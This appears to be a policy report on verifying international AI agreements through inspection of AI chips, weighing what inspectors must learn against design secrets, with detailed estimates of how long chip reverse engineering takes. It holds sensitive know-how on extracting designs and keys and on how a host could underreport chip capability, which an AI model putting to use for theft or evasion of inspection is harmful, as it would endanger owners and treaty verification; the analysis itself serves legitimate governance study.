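# Verifying arms-control compliance for AI chips without disclosing their designs

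## What must an inspector learn about an AI chip, and what does its owner want to hide?

AI chips are processors built for the parallel arithmetic on which artificial intelligence (AI) depends. They include the graphics processing units (GPUs) in commercial data centres and the custom accelerators that some companies design for themselves. Developers train their largest AI models on many thousands of these chips at once, which takes a building and megawatts of power. The chips are therefore harder to hide than data and algorithms, which are also easy to copy, so most proposals for checking an international agreement on AI start with the chips.

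The host is the state or company that owns the chips under inspection, and the inspector is the party that checks whether the host complies (technical papers call them the "prover" and the "verifier"). The host has usually spent years on its chips and does not want a rival to learn the design. Mittelsteadt (2021) briefly addresses this worry in *AI Verification*, a report mostly about military drones, arguing that chips are too complex for an inspector with little time and equipment to learn much from them. Whether that answer is good enough depends on what the inspector needs to know and what the host has to lose.

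### Verification and Nitze's standard

In arms control, verification means collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is keeping its obligations. Mittelsteadt takes this definition from the United Nations and warns that computer scientists use the word to mean checking that software behaves as expected.

No verification catches everything, so negotiators need a standard for how much is enough. The usual one comes from Paul Nitze, an American arms-control negotiator who defended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 before the US Senate. The treaty abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) records that Nitze called verification effective if the United States could detect any "militarily significant" violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation.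 In 1992 the secretary of state, James Baker, added that verification should detect patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk.

According to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a press report of Nitze's testimony, he told the senators that no verification regime could rule out missiles hidden in the Soviet Union. But a hidden force big enough to matter would be costly and risky, and without test flights the Soviets would trust it less every year.

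The standard depends on the size of a violation and how long it takes to benefit the violator. For AI chips, a larger violation takes less time. Suppose a host has declared a data centre, meaning it has reported the site and its contents, with 10,000 accelerators of its own design. The agreement lets the host run existing AI models there but forbids it to train a new model above a certain size. Suppose the forbidden training run would occupy all 10,000 chips for three months, or 30,000 chip-months. The same work would take five years on 500 chips hidden elsewhere, but six months on 5,000. An inspector who checks once a year can therefore tolerate missing 500 hidden chips but not 5,000, which would let the host finish the run between checks.

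These calculations are rough. Better training methods reduce the computation needed over time, and *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately assumes that this progress may be rapid. A gap that is tolerable today could therefore become serious during the life of an agreement. Still, the order of magnitude fits other proposals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), limits its analysis to "large-scale" AI, meaning work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months.

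Part of Nitze's reassurance does not apply to chips, because missiles need test flights that other states can observe, while a host can test hidden chips indoors at any time.

### Three things to check

An agreement might require the inspector to check that the number of chips matches the declaration, that the chips have certain features, or that the host uses them only as the agreement allows. These checks require very different amounts of knowledge about the chips.

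Counting chips requires the inspector to learn the least. If the 10,000 accelerators sit eight to a server, she has 1,250 servers to find. She must recognise the chips and tell each one from the others, or the host could show her the same server twice. Harack and colleagues discuss identifying chips by secret keys inside them. Where occasional physical visits suffice, they also consider adhesive glitter, photographed so that the inspector can recognise the pattern later. They think it very unlikely that an inspector relying on her own senses would pick up highly sensitive information in a data centre. She would mainly see what she is there to inspect, roughly the layout of the building, the inventory and the connections between machines.

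Counting chips is not enough when the host designed them itself, because the inspector also needs to know how fast they are, and an accelerator that nobody sells may have no public data sheet. The inspector could ask the host to run a speed test, but this only gives a minimum, because the host can deliberately slow the chip down. Power draw and the size of the silicon help set a rough maximum. The inspector therefore needs some technical facts about the chip, but nothing as detailed as its circuit diagrams.

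Counting the declared chips also cannot show that there are no others. Hafemeister lists six Soviet violations of the INF Treaty from the US government's own report, such as leaving two missiles at a base from which they should have been removed, and judges that none was militarily significant. But there were also 72 undeclared Soviet-made SS-23 missiles in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The United States first learned of them in 1990, when East Germany announced that it was eliminating its own. (The Soviets said they had transferred the missiles before the treaty took effect.) Even a perfect count at every declared site would have missed them. To find undeclared chips, an inspector would need to search factories, sales records and intelligence, and access to the chip's design would help very little.

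Checking features is much harder. Suppose the agreement requires each accelerator to have a cap on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Such a cap would hamper large training runs, in which thousands of chips work on one model and must keep exchanging results. The inspector must establish that the cap exists in the silicon and that the host has no way around it. The second task is harder because a way around the cap could be almost anywhere in the chip, and Harack and colleagues point out that showing the absence of something takes far more evidence than showing its presence. The chip might contain a hardware Trojan, a hidden change to the circuits that makes it behave differently from its declared design. To rule this out by direct examination, an inspector would want the complete design and some proof that the physical chips match it. Baker and colleagues list proving that match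 as an open research problem.

The same accelerator can run a permitted model and train a forbidden one, so, as Harack and colleagues note, an outsider can learn only a limited amount about what a data centre is doing from its size and hardware. To check how the chips are used, the inspector needs evidence about their computations, which in principle she could get without seeing the circuits. How much the design matters depends on where the evidence comes from. If the chip produces a signed statement about the software it is running, which engineers call attestation, she has to trust the circuits that produce the statement. If separate equipment monitors the chip from outside, she mainly needs to know how fast the chip should run and how much power it should draw.

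### How a chip comes to be, and what is secret at each stage

Design starts with a plan for how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how much memory sits next to them, and how data moves between the two. Engineers then write the hardware description, the source code from which software generates the circuits. This is the most readable form of the design, with named parts and comments from which a competent engineer can learn both how the chip works and why it works that way. The host keeps it from competitors, most contractors and usually the factory. It probably also keeps its value longer than any other design file, because engineers reuse large parts of one chip in the next. A rival could still profit from it several product generations later.

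Software then converts the description into a netlist, which lists the chip's logic gates and the connections between them. This step removes much of the explanation of the design. Someone who obtains the netlist can simulate the chip or look for weak points in it, but must first work out what many millions of gates do together. Contractors who help with the later stages of design may see some or all of the netlist.

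From the netlist, engineers and their software produce the layout, the geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. The layout must go to the chip's manufacturer, so unless the host owns a factory, at least one outside company has a copy. For advanced chips, the host has little choice of manufacturer, because Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. A layout also contains other companies' secrets, such as details of the factory's process and circuit blocks licensed from other firms, so even a host willing to show its layout to an inspector might not have the right to do so. A layout becomes outdated as a template for copying sooner than a hardware description does, because it fits one manufacturing process and is of limited use to a thief without access to that process.

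The factory prints the layout onto silicon and cuts out the dies, the small rectangles that carry the circuits. Anyone who obtains a die can try to recover the layout by removing the layers one at a time and imaging each, which destroys the chip and requires a well-equipped laboratory. The host therefore has to keep track of spare and broken chips as well as design files.

A chip needs firmware, the low-level programs that start it and control its power, memory and connections. An attacker would mainly want to find flaws in the firmware. The host can fix most flaws with an update, after which knowing about them no longer helps the attacker. But some of the start-up code is usually built permanently into the silicon, and a flaw there lasts as long as the chip does.

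Finally, the host wants to hide its secret keys. A modern accelerator typically holds its own key, which it uses to identify itself, and the host keeps a separate signing key off the chip to mark firmware as genuine. A thief could use a chip's key to impersonate that chip, or the signing key to write firmware that all 10,000 accelerators would accept. Both keys stay valuable until the host replaces them or retires the chips. A typical key is only a few hundred bits long, so the complexity of the rest of the chip doesn't protect it from someone who has found a way to read it.

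How long a design secret matters depends on what the thief wants it for. Someone who wants to copy the chip will lose interest in its netlist once better chips are on the market, perhaps after a few years. But someone planning to sabotage or break into the data centre can use the netlist for as long as the accelerators stay in service.

### The secrets of the workload

Chips also hold sensitive information while they run. Baker and colleagues name model weights, algorithms and the data of developers and users as the AI industry's main secrets. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and suitable chips can run the model without having paid to train it. A thief needs a factory to make use of a stolen chip layout, but not to use stolen weights. Weights lose much of their value when a better model appears, which at the recent pace can happen within a year.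 Training methods may stay valuable for longer, and users' personal data stays sensitive more or less indefinitely. If the host rents out part of the data centre, its customers also have secrets there, which they may want to keep from both the host and the inspector.

A host needs different precautions to protect an accelerator's design and its workload, so it has to separately assess how an inspection procedure could expose each. Inspectors who are given an unplugged accelerator to study can learn about its circuits, but the working memory that held the weights loses its contents soon after the power goes off. A complete record of what the accelerator computed could expose the weights and training data while revealing comparatively little about the circuits.

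### Chips for sale and chips kept in-house

Design secrecy is much less of a concern for chips sold on the open market, because an inspector's government can buy the same GPU and study it in its own laboratory for two years. A visit to a data centre would add almost nothing except the keys of the particular chips on site and any changes the host has made to those chips. The seller still guards the hardware description and the signing key, but neither is kept in a customer's data centre. Often the customer could not disclose the design anyway, because the seller never shared it.

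If the host has never sold accelerators like the 10,000 in the example, an inspection may be the first time a foreigner comes within reach of one, and even basic facts like its speed and memory may be state secrets. These chips are also harder to check. An inspector can compare a purchased GPU with others of the same model bought elsewhere, and a difference would be a sign of tampering. But every sample of an in-house accelerator comes from the host, so she has no independent one to use for comparison. The host could therefore hide something most easily in the chips whose designs it most wants to protect.

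Google's accelerators are an intermediate case. For years, Google rented out computing time on them but kept the chips in its own buildings, so customers could measure the chips' speed but could not take them apart.

### Distrust on both sides

The host has reason to suspect that the inspector is a spy. Harack and colleagues describe a general trade-off in arms control between transparency and security, because the openness that demonstrates compliance can also expose weaknesses. They cite Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. A host may therefore refuse access for reasons unrelated to cheating, and outsiders can't distinguish that refusal from one meant to hide a violation.

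The inspector has to assume that the host will cheat if it can do so undetected. Harack and colleagues design their proposals for states that try to demonstrate compliance while also looking for ways around the checks.

Chips are awkward to verify because each side may also have built equipment that the other relies on. In the example data centre, the host designed the accelerators, wrote their firmware and issued their keys, so any report a chip produces about itself depends on the host's own work. Conversely, if the inspector brings power meters or devices that copy the data passing between chips, the host has to worry about what else those devices record and where they send it. Imported chips can be suspect for the same reason, and Harack and colleagues mention that a state could secretly modify the chips it delivers to another.

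The UN Scientific Advisory Board proposes that several states jointly audit hardware and software, to build confidence that nobody has put in a secret "backdoor". This would probably work for the inspector's own devices, since their builders can keep them simple and publish the designs. But a thorough joint audit of the accelerators would require the host to reveal the design it wants to protect.

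## Why might a chip's complexity protect its design during an inspection?

Mittelsteadt wrote his report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, with drones in mind rather than data centres. Many campaigners wanted rules to stop AI from deciding when a weapon fires. To enforce such a rule on a drone, an inspector would have to find out whether it contained AI that could control the weapon. Many experts thought she would need to read all of the drone's software, because any unread part might contain the forbidden program. No military was likely to allow that, and she might not understand the code anyway.

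### Open and closed zones in a drone

A drone has subsystems for tasks such as navigation, communications, targeting and firing, and many of them don't affect who fires the weapon. Mittelsteadt proposes that states divide these subsystems into "quarantine zones", which stay closed, and "verification zones", which the inspector may examine. The inspector assumes that every closed zone contains AI. In the open zones, the inspector examines the hardware or code to trace where the instructions come from.

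Suppose a rule allows a drone to fire only on a human order. The subsystem that releases its weapons is open to inspection, and the one that manages its fuel is closed. The inspector checks the weapons subsystem for AI, then traces the connections into it. If any of them come from a closed subsystem, she cannot rule out that AI controls the weapons. The drone passes if they all come from open subsystems without AI, such as a receiver for a human operator's commands.

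The host can separate the zones by leaving out any physical connection between them. Alternatively, a program at the entrance to the weapons subsystem can accept target coordinates from a navigation AI but reject any order to fire. The inspector would have to read that program, but it could be short.

Mittelsteadt concedes that many current weapons are too interconnected for this and would need substantial redesign. But the host would then know in advance which parts the inspector will see and could keep its most secret technology out of them. This protection does not depend on the inspector's skill or the hardware's complexity.

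### The assumption in the footnote

For states that refuse to show any code, Mittelsteadt suggests inspecting only the hardware. The inspector would check whether the weapons subsystem contains an AI chip or connects to one elsewhere. He thinks states might even allow a hardware inspection of the whole drone, because it would expose fewer secrets than a software inspection.

He explains in a footnote that the complexity and sensitive details of hardware are "often invisible to the naked eye". He therefore assumes, without citing evidence, that an inspector could not easily steal substantial design secrets without the time and resources to analyse the components in depth. An inspector reading software, by contrast, would see every secret in the code. He adds that his report has probably missed some secrecy risks, and that policymakers should ask engineers which secrets a hardware inspection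 would endanger.

A chip's complexity makes it hard to work out what its billions of transistors do, but this matters only once someone has images of the circuits. During a short visit, the host's secrets are safe mainly because the inspector can't see the circuits. The smallest features of a modern chip are much smaller than the wavelength of visible light, so even a good optical microscope cannot resolve them. They also lie beneath many layers of wiring, and manufacturers usually mount high-end processors face down, so an inspector who removed the cooler would see only the blank back of the silicon.

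Chips also differ less from software than they seem to. Software source code is easy to steal because an engineer can understand it as she reads and copy it in seconds. Chips have source code too, called the hardware description, and an inspector who read it would learn at least as much. The host is protected because it shows the inspector the finished chip and withholds the hardware description.

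### What the inspector can see

The outside of a chip still reveals a lot about it, starting with its markings. In August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine announced that it had found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots and drones, in a Russian cruise missile (*Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile*, 2026). According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*, the marking TE980M-A1 matches a version of the module with eight processor cores and a peak speed of 157 trillion operations per second. But markings can also mislead. HotHardware says the chip was packaged in October 2025, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* says March. A host can also print any markings it likes on its own chips.

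If the host has designed the accelerator itself and the marking means nothing to outsiders, an expert can still learn from the following:

- The size of the package and the die. With the cooler off, she can measure the silicon. A die of 800 square millimetres has room for roughly 80 billion transistors if the factory fits 100 million into each square millimetre. Standard equipment cannot print a single die much larger than that, so several large dies in one package suggest that the designers needed more circuitry than one could hold.
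- The memory stacks. Large accelerators have small towers of memory chips right beside the processor. Few companies make them, and the speed of each generation is public. Six stacks that each deliver up to 0.8 terabytes per second give a maximum of about 5 terabytes per second, and this figure often limits how fast a chip can run a large model. Some packages include blank pieces of silicon for support, so the true number of stacks may be lower.
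- The board layout. The voltage regulators around the chip show roughly how much power the board can supply.
- The links. The number and type of connectors suggest how fast the chip can exchange data with others, and so whether the host built it for large training runs.
- The cooling. A litre of water per minute that leaves the chip 10°C warmer than it arrived carries away about 700 watts. An expert who knows the flow and the temperatures can therefore estimate the power draw, even if she never sees the chip itself.

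Together these clues give the inspector a fair idea of how powerful the accelerator is, but they do not reveal its netlist. The complexity of the circuits does not hide an in-house accelerator's speed and memory, which the host may want to keep secret. The host could leave the coolers on and cover the boards, but the inspector would then have less evidence for checking the declaration.

The parts a weapon lacks can also reveal how it works. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes a Russian drone with only one satellite-navigation module. Its makers had probably given up on satellite signals, which Ukraine jams, and the drone presumably navigated by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that some Russian drones had computing modules but no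 antennas for remote control, which Ukrainian experts took as one sign that the drones flew autonomously.

This is close to the inspection Mittelsteadt had in mind, and it also shows the limits of visual examination. To learn what the drones would attack, the experts had to read a module's code and images, which Russia had left unencrypted. For the missile, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine said only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI. These investigators also had wreckage in their possession, which a visiting inspector would not.

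Mittelsteadt doubts that inspectors could always recognise an AI chip. Designs vary widely, and engineers would first have to agree on visible features that distinguish AI chips from others. He expected purpose-built chips to become the norm, citing a McKinsey forecast that they would make up 70% of the chips in AI systems within five years. But the Jetson module combines ordinary processor cores, a GPU and dedicated AI circuits, so an inspector who could not read the markings might mistake it for an ordinary small computer.

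The absence of an AI chip also doesn't prove that a drone is free of AI, because ordinary processors can run AI, usually more slowly. ITC.ua's *Найменший у світі автопілот* ("The world's smallest autopilot") describes a 100-gram device that, according to its developers, finds and tracks targets in live video on a four-core general-purpose processor. Mittelsteadt anticipated this problem for small drones and thought that large ones would probably need faster chips. He calls the method blunt and recommends it mainly as a first check, to decide which weapons to examine more closely.

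### The argument in steps

Spelled out in full, the argument that complexity protects a chip's design looks like this:

1. The valuable design secrets are in circuits that an inspector cannot see and could not quickly understand.
2. Recovering them takes a long study of the chip with special equipment.
3. The host can deny the inspector the opportunity for such a study.
4. Whatever she can learn without it is of little value to her government.
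5. What she can learn is nevertheless enough to judge whether the host complies.

Therefore, an inspection can establish compliance without giving away substantial design secrets.

Mittelsteadt assumes that the circuits are hard to see and that stealing them takes time and resources. Whether the host can deny inspectors that time and those resources depends on how it runs the inspection. Anderson and Kuhn (1996) support him on this point in *Tamper Resistance*, a paper on attacks against smartcards and other security chips. They write that the critical question is always whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to the device, and that fairly simple measures may suffice if the opponent cannot.

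Banks, for example, protect customers' PINs with a safe-like computer. A service engineer could disable its tamper protection on one visit and extract the keys on the next, but banks accept this risk because they keep the machine under observation and closely control service visits. An arms inspector would also return, so the host would have to watch what she touches on every visit, even if each visit seems harmless by itself.

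The argument is weaker where it requires the visible facts to be useless to a spy but sufficient for an inspector. Both could be true of a drone with a retail module, since the module's specifications are public and the agreement may require only a rough check. The two requirements conflict for an in-house accelerator, because the more the inspector can tell about the chip's speed from the outside, the more her government learns about a chip it has never been able to buy.

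### Protection that only has to last long enough

The argument is much stronger if the host needs only temporary secrecy. The US Department of Defense takes this approach, which it calls "anti-tamper", to weapons that an enemy might capture. The aim is to make tampering "so time consuming, expensive, and difficult" that a new generation has replaced the technology by the time anyone succeeds. Mittelsteadt quotes this standard only for software, but his source, Cain's cybersecurity master's project *Anti-Tamper Technology* (2013), applies it to hardware as well. The GAO, the US Congress's auditor, states in *DOD Needs to Better Support Program Managers' Implementation of Anti-Tamper Protection* (2004) that the techniques will not prevent exploitation, only delay or discourage it.

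A chip's complexity can protect its design by making the chip take too long to understand, even if a rival could eventually understand it. Let *T* be the time a rival needs to turn access to a chip into usable knowledge, and *V* the time for which that knowledge stays valuable. The secret is safe enough if *T* is at least as long as *V*. Otherwise, the rival benefits for *V* − *T*. If copying an accelerator takes three years and better chips will overtake it in four, the rival gets one useful year, which may not justify the effort.

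Huber and Scott (1999), in *The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition*, apply this reasoning to a custom chip in a weapon. They argue that if commercial chips will match it within three to five years, investing heavily in protecting it may not make much sense, because its advantage will soon disappear. AI accelerators also become outdated quickly, so the reasoning suits them well if the host is mainly worried about copying.

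But *V* depends on what the rival wants. Huber and Scott distinguish exploiting a technology to improve or transfer it from exploiting it to defeat the weapon. If the rival wants to sabotage the chips, *V* lasts until the host retires them. The delay can also be shorter than expected. Huber and Scott recount that the Soviet Union obtained the American AIM-9 air-to-air missile in the 1950s and quickly produced its own version.

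Weapons designers also build in the delay deliberately. Huber and Scott list opaque coatings that damage a chip when removed, components that destroy themselves, and encryption. The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015) requires such protections to be evaluated independently of the weapon's own programme. An ordinary accelerator may have few of these protections. Its complexity is a by-product of making it fast, so the host should not count on a long *T* until someone has measured how long extraction takes.

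### From drones to data centres

Later proposals, including those of Baker and colleagues and Harack and colleagues, focus on data centres. The host has declared the AI chips there, so the inspector no longer has to determine whether the building contains any, and a visual inspection mainly helps her count them.

The zones also work less well in data centres than in drones. In a drone, the host can put the forbidden function, firing without a human order, in a separate subsystem and open only that to the inspector. In a data centre, the same accelerators do both permitted and forbidden work, so the host has no separate part to open. The rule that every closed zone is assumed to contain AI would still be useful, since an inspector could treat a locked room as if it were full of chips.

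The inspector would also spend much longer near the hardware in a data centre than near a drone. At two minutes per server, inspecting the 1,250 servers in the example data centre would take about 42 hours, or a working week. That allows only 15 seconds per accelerator, too little to study a chip seriously while it stays in place. But a rival's laboratory could study a stolen chip for as long as it needed, and a theft would be easier to overlook in a data centre. A drone has only a few chips, so its owner would notice if one disappeared, whereas the data centre has 10,000 accelerators plus spares.

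The host also has more to lose if the chip is an in-house accelerator, which may be among the most valuable secrets in the building. The chip in a drone may be an ordinary retail product. Tom's Hardware found a German shop selling the module from the Russian missile for €685. If the agreement caps how fast the accelerator exchanges data, the inspector cannot confirm the cap by looking, because it is built into circuitry she cannot see, and the host relies on that to protect the design.

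## How long does it take to extract a chip's design?

Laboratories have extracted chip designs for decades to investigate faults, settle patent disputes or look for hidden changes, so there is published evidence on how long it takes. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) surveys 187 papers on the subject. To extract a design, engineers first recover the netlist from the silicon, then work out what the netlist does.

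Most of this evidence comes from old chips. The papers that name a manufacturing generation mostly cover those from 180 to 28 nanometres, which factories introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four papers cover the next kind of transistor, introduced in about 2012, and none cover the newest kind, from about 2022. Recent AI chips belong to these later generations, so any figure for them is an extrapolation. Karadağ and colleagues write that the cost of equipment and skilled people concentrates practical use in national security and supply-chain checks. Laboratories that do such work have little reason to publish, so the lack of papers on newer chips doesn't show that extracting their designs is impossible.

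### Opening the chip and removing its layers

Most chips come in plastic packages, which engineers dissolve with acid. Advanced packages can hold several dies under one metal lid, which engineers mill off. Removing the package is the best documented step, since researchers have published the acid mixtures and temperatures they used.

The engineers then usually cut straight down through all the layers of one chip, destroying it. Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) explain in *CRESS* that the cut face shows the materials, the dimensions and the manufacturing generation. The engineers need these facts to plan the next step, delayering, in which they remove the layers of another chip one at a time with chemicals, polishing or an ion beam.

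Delayering a large chip is difficult because the surface has to stay flat. An 814-square-millimetre die is about 28 millimetres across, and the lowest wiring layers of a recent chip are roughly 50 nanometres thick. Removing one of those layers evenly is like shaving less than a fifth of a millimetre off a football pitch. Polishing too deep in one corner permanently destroys that part of the next layer. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that perfect results require several samples of the same chip. The time needed to extract a design therefore depends largely on how many attempts fail.

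The equipment for preparing and imaging chips costs millions of dollars. Its operators need experience and, according to *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019), a good understanding of the physics, partly for their own safety.

### Imaging every layer

Once a layer is exposed, a scanning electron microscope moves a beam across it and records one pixel at a time. The imaging time is roughly the number of pixels multiplied by the time the beam spends on each.

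Nobody has published a measurement for a chip like Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, so the times here are estimates. Nvidia gives the H100's die size as 814 square millimetres. With pixels 10 nanometres wide, an image of each layer has about 8.1 trillion pixels. A microscope that records 20 million pixels a second would need 4.7 days to image one layer and 94 days to image 20.

The speed is optimistic for a single beam. It leaves 50 billionths of a second for each pixel, and shorter times make noisier images. University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) lists times per pixel of 3.2 to 100 millionths of a second, which are 64 to 2,000 times longer. At the slowest setting, with pixels of about 10 nanometres, imaging a chip 1.5 millimetres square takes 31 days.

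Measured times are also much longer than the estimate. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues imaged one layer of each of four chips to look for hidden changes. Each chip took between 23 and 53 hours for an area of about one to two square millimetres. The 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours for 0.96 square millimetres. At that pace, one layer of the 814-square-millimetre die would take about three and a half years.

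The pixels are also too large for the finest layers. According to Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, some wiring in current chips may be only a few nanometres across, and a 10-nanometre pixel would blur such a wire into its surroundings. Halving the width of the pixels quadruples their number, with these results for the same die:

| Pixel width | Pixels per layer | One layer, 20 million pixels a second | 20 layers, 20 million pixels a second | 20 layers, 3.2 millionths of a second per pixel |
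|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nm | 8.1 trillion | 4.7 days | 3 months | 16.5 years |
| 5 nm | 33 trillion | 19 days | 1 year | 66 years |
| 2.5 nm | 130 trillion | 75 days | 4 years | 264 years |

The number of wiring and transistor layers an analyst would image is also uncertain, and twenty is a guess. Baker and colleagues quote the equipment maker ASML's figure of "up to 100 layers" for modern chips. That figure probably counts every pattern the factory prints. Imaging 100 layers at 10 nanometres would take about 15 months.

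But an analyst would not image every layer equally finely, because the wires get thicker towards the top of the chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that imaging the contact layer, just above the transistors, costs 16 times as much as imaging a metal layer, which is the increase that pixels a quarter as wide would produce. If the lowest five layers need 2.5-nanometre pixels and the other 15 need only 10-nanometre pixels, imaging them all at 20 million pixels a second would again take about 15 months. This is more realistic for one fast microscope than three months, and it still assumes that no layer has to be imaged twice.

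### More microscopes or a smaller target

A government that badly wanted the design would not use just one microscope. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to work in parallel. They have inspectors in mind who are checking chips for hidden changes, but a spy could do the same:

- The laboratory can take a separate chip for each layer, strip each chip to a different depth and image them all at once. The 15 months then shrink to 75 days, the time for one of the finest layers.
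- It can image several samples of the same layer at the same time. It needs more than one anyway, to remove noise.
- It can divide up a single layer, either by cutting the chip into pieces or by using a microscope with many beams.

Microscopes with dozens of beams are already on sale. Sixty beams, each recording 20 million pixels a second, would image a layer at 2.5 nanometres in about 30 hours, compared with 75 days for one beam. Baker and colleagues also point to machines with 260,000 beams, but these draw the patterns from which factories print chips rather than take images. Engineers can therefore control very many beams, but an imaging machine would also have to detect the signal from each one separately.

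Working on many layers in parallel saves time but requires more money and chips. Three samples for each of 20 layers come to 60 chips. If a laboratory can buy GPUs on the open market for, say, $30,000 each, 60 would cost less than $2 million, which is far less than the microscopes cost. If the host has never sold the accelerator, someone would have to obtain 60 without the host noticing. A laboratory with only two or three samples has to remove and image the layers mostly in sequence, and one bad mistake could set it back to the start. The host can therefore delay extraction considerably by keeping the number of missing chips very low.

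The laboratory can save even more time by imaging only part of the chip. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* describes analysts who examine only the region that interests them, and Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only a known security module. At 2.5 nanometres per pixel, a block of one square millimetre has 160 billion pixels per layer. One microscope working at 20 million pixels a second would image 20 layers of it in under two days. At the slower pace Puschner and colleagues measured on their 28-nanometre chip, 20 layers would take about a month. Polishing is also easier because only a small area has to stay flat.

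A rival may want only a small block of the chip. It would look for the circuits that store keys or check firmware if it planned to break into the host's accelerators, but it could start with one arithmetic unit if it wanted to learn from the design, since an accelerator contains thousands of copies of the same unit. The size of the whole die overstates the work, although the rival first has to find the right block.

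### X-ray imaging

Electron microscopes image only the surface, so engineers have to destroy the chip to image all of it. X-rays pass through the layers. The sharpest X-ray method is ptychography, in which a narrow beam scans overlapping spots on the sample and a computer reconstructs the image from how the X-rays scatter. Combining images from many angles gives a three-dimensional picture.

Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland used X-rays in 2017 to image part of an Intel chip. *SLS-2*, an article on the institute's X-ray source, gives the resolution as 15 nanometres and the region as 10 micrometres across. This was too coarse to capture the transistors of modern chips, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*. Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz (2024), in *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography*,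 reached 4 nanometres, which was fine enough to study individual transistors. But the sample was less than 5 micrometres across, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. An 814-square-millimetre die would make more than 30 million pieces of that size.

Larger samples can be imaged at lower resolution. For *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022), researchers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States imaged a piece of a 16-nanometre chip measuring 25 by 93 micrometres. They recorded some 60,000 positions at each of about 350 angles, at 500 positions a second, which takes about 12 hours. At the same pace, the whole die would take more than 450 years. In *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography* (2022), Batey, Rau and Cipiccia scanned up to 273 square micrometres a second. At that speed, a single view of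 the die would take five weeks, but all the layers would lie on top of one another in the image. A three-dimensional image of a cube 20 micrometres wide took them just under three hours.

All these experiments used a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that fills a large building and produces very intense X-rays. Fonseca and colleagues, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, are trying to do without one. Using a new detector beside a modified electron microscope, they imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a chip made with a 130-nanometre process in just over 10 hours. The same region had previously taken them about 240 hours, and they think two hours might be enough. But the resolution was only 75 to 80 nanometres, and they expect synchrotrons will always be faster and sharper. No equipment that an inspector could bring into a data centre could read the circuits of a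 modern chip.

X-ray imaging can also require thinning the chip, even though it is called "non-destructive". Fonseca and colleagues thinned their chip until only six circuit layers and a little silicon remained. *BeST* (2026), an experiment at the German synchrotron PETRA III, used a microcontroller thinned from the back. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) uses a variant called laminography, in which the beam strikes the chip at an angle. This suits flat samples, but the image is less certain in depth. For now, X-rays are a way to look closely at a small spot that the laboratory has already located.

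### Turning the images into a netlist

The microscope images each layer in small, overlapping tiles. Software first has to join the tiles and then align the layers so that each vertical connection meets the right wires. A typical scan has up to 1,000 images, according to Hepp and colleagues. With tiles 20 micrometres wide, the 814-square-millimetre die would need about two million per layer. Even at one byte per pixel and the coarsest setting in the table, each layer would take up eight terabytes.

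Next, the software has to recognise the circuits. Designers assemble most of a digital chip from standard cells, which are ready-made gates that look the same wherever they occur. The software can therefore compare each part of the image with a library of known cells. Analysts who don't have the factory's library must first build their own from the images. Machine learning helps, but a model trained on one chip often fails on another, because materials, shapes and image quality differ. Karadağ and colleagues expect people will still have to correct the results.

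Dust alone could cause a lot of correction work. Puschner and colleagues found that dust or debris caused false alarms at 161 of 3.4 million cells. At that rate, a chip with a billion cells would have about 47,000 such errors. If each took a minute to correct, one person would be busy for about 20 working weeks. Puschner and colleagues could also compare their images with the chips' layouts. A spy would not have the layout of a stolen chip, so errors would be harder to notice.

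Some errors are invisible in the images. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-examined the same pictures, which show the transistor layer from the back. They found pairs of cells that look the same but have different functions, often with one giving the opposite output of the other. Such pairs were more common in the smallest generation. Dorschel and colleagues limit their claim to images of the transistor layer from the back, and an analyst who also images the wiring inside the cells might be able to tell them apart.

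Once the software has identified the cells, it traces the wires between them and produces the netlist. If a speck in the image joins two wires, the netlist will join them too, which may change what the circuit appears to do.

Imaging is clearly the slowest step for a laboratory with one microscope. With enough microscopes, the slowest steps are probably delayering evenly and correcting the netlist, which depend on skilled people and don't get much faster with more machines. Published results are weak evidence of how well this work goes. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results of only seven of the 30 papers in the survey whose authors had shared data or software.

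### Working out what the circuits do

In a netlist, a line of code that adds two numbers appears as hundreds of unnamed gates scattered among millions of others. Hepp and colleagues describe netlist analysis as exploratory, with no fixed order of steps. An analyst might look for groups of wires that carry one number, compare blocks with known designs or trace the circuits that control the rest. How long this takes depends on the goal. Finding where the chip stores its key may require understanding only a small part of the netlist, while redesigning the chip requires understanding most of it.

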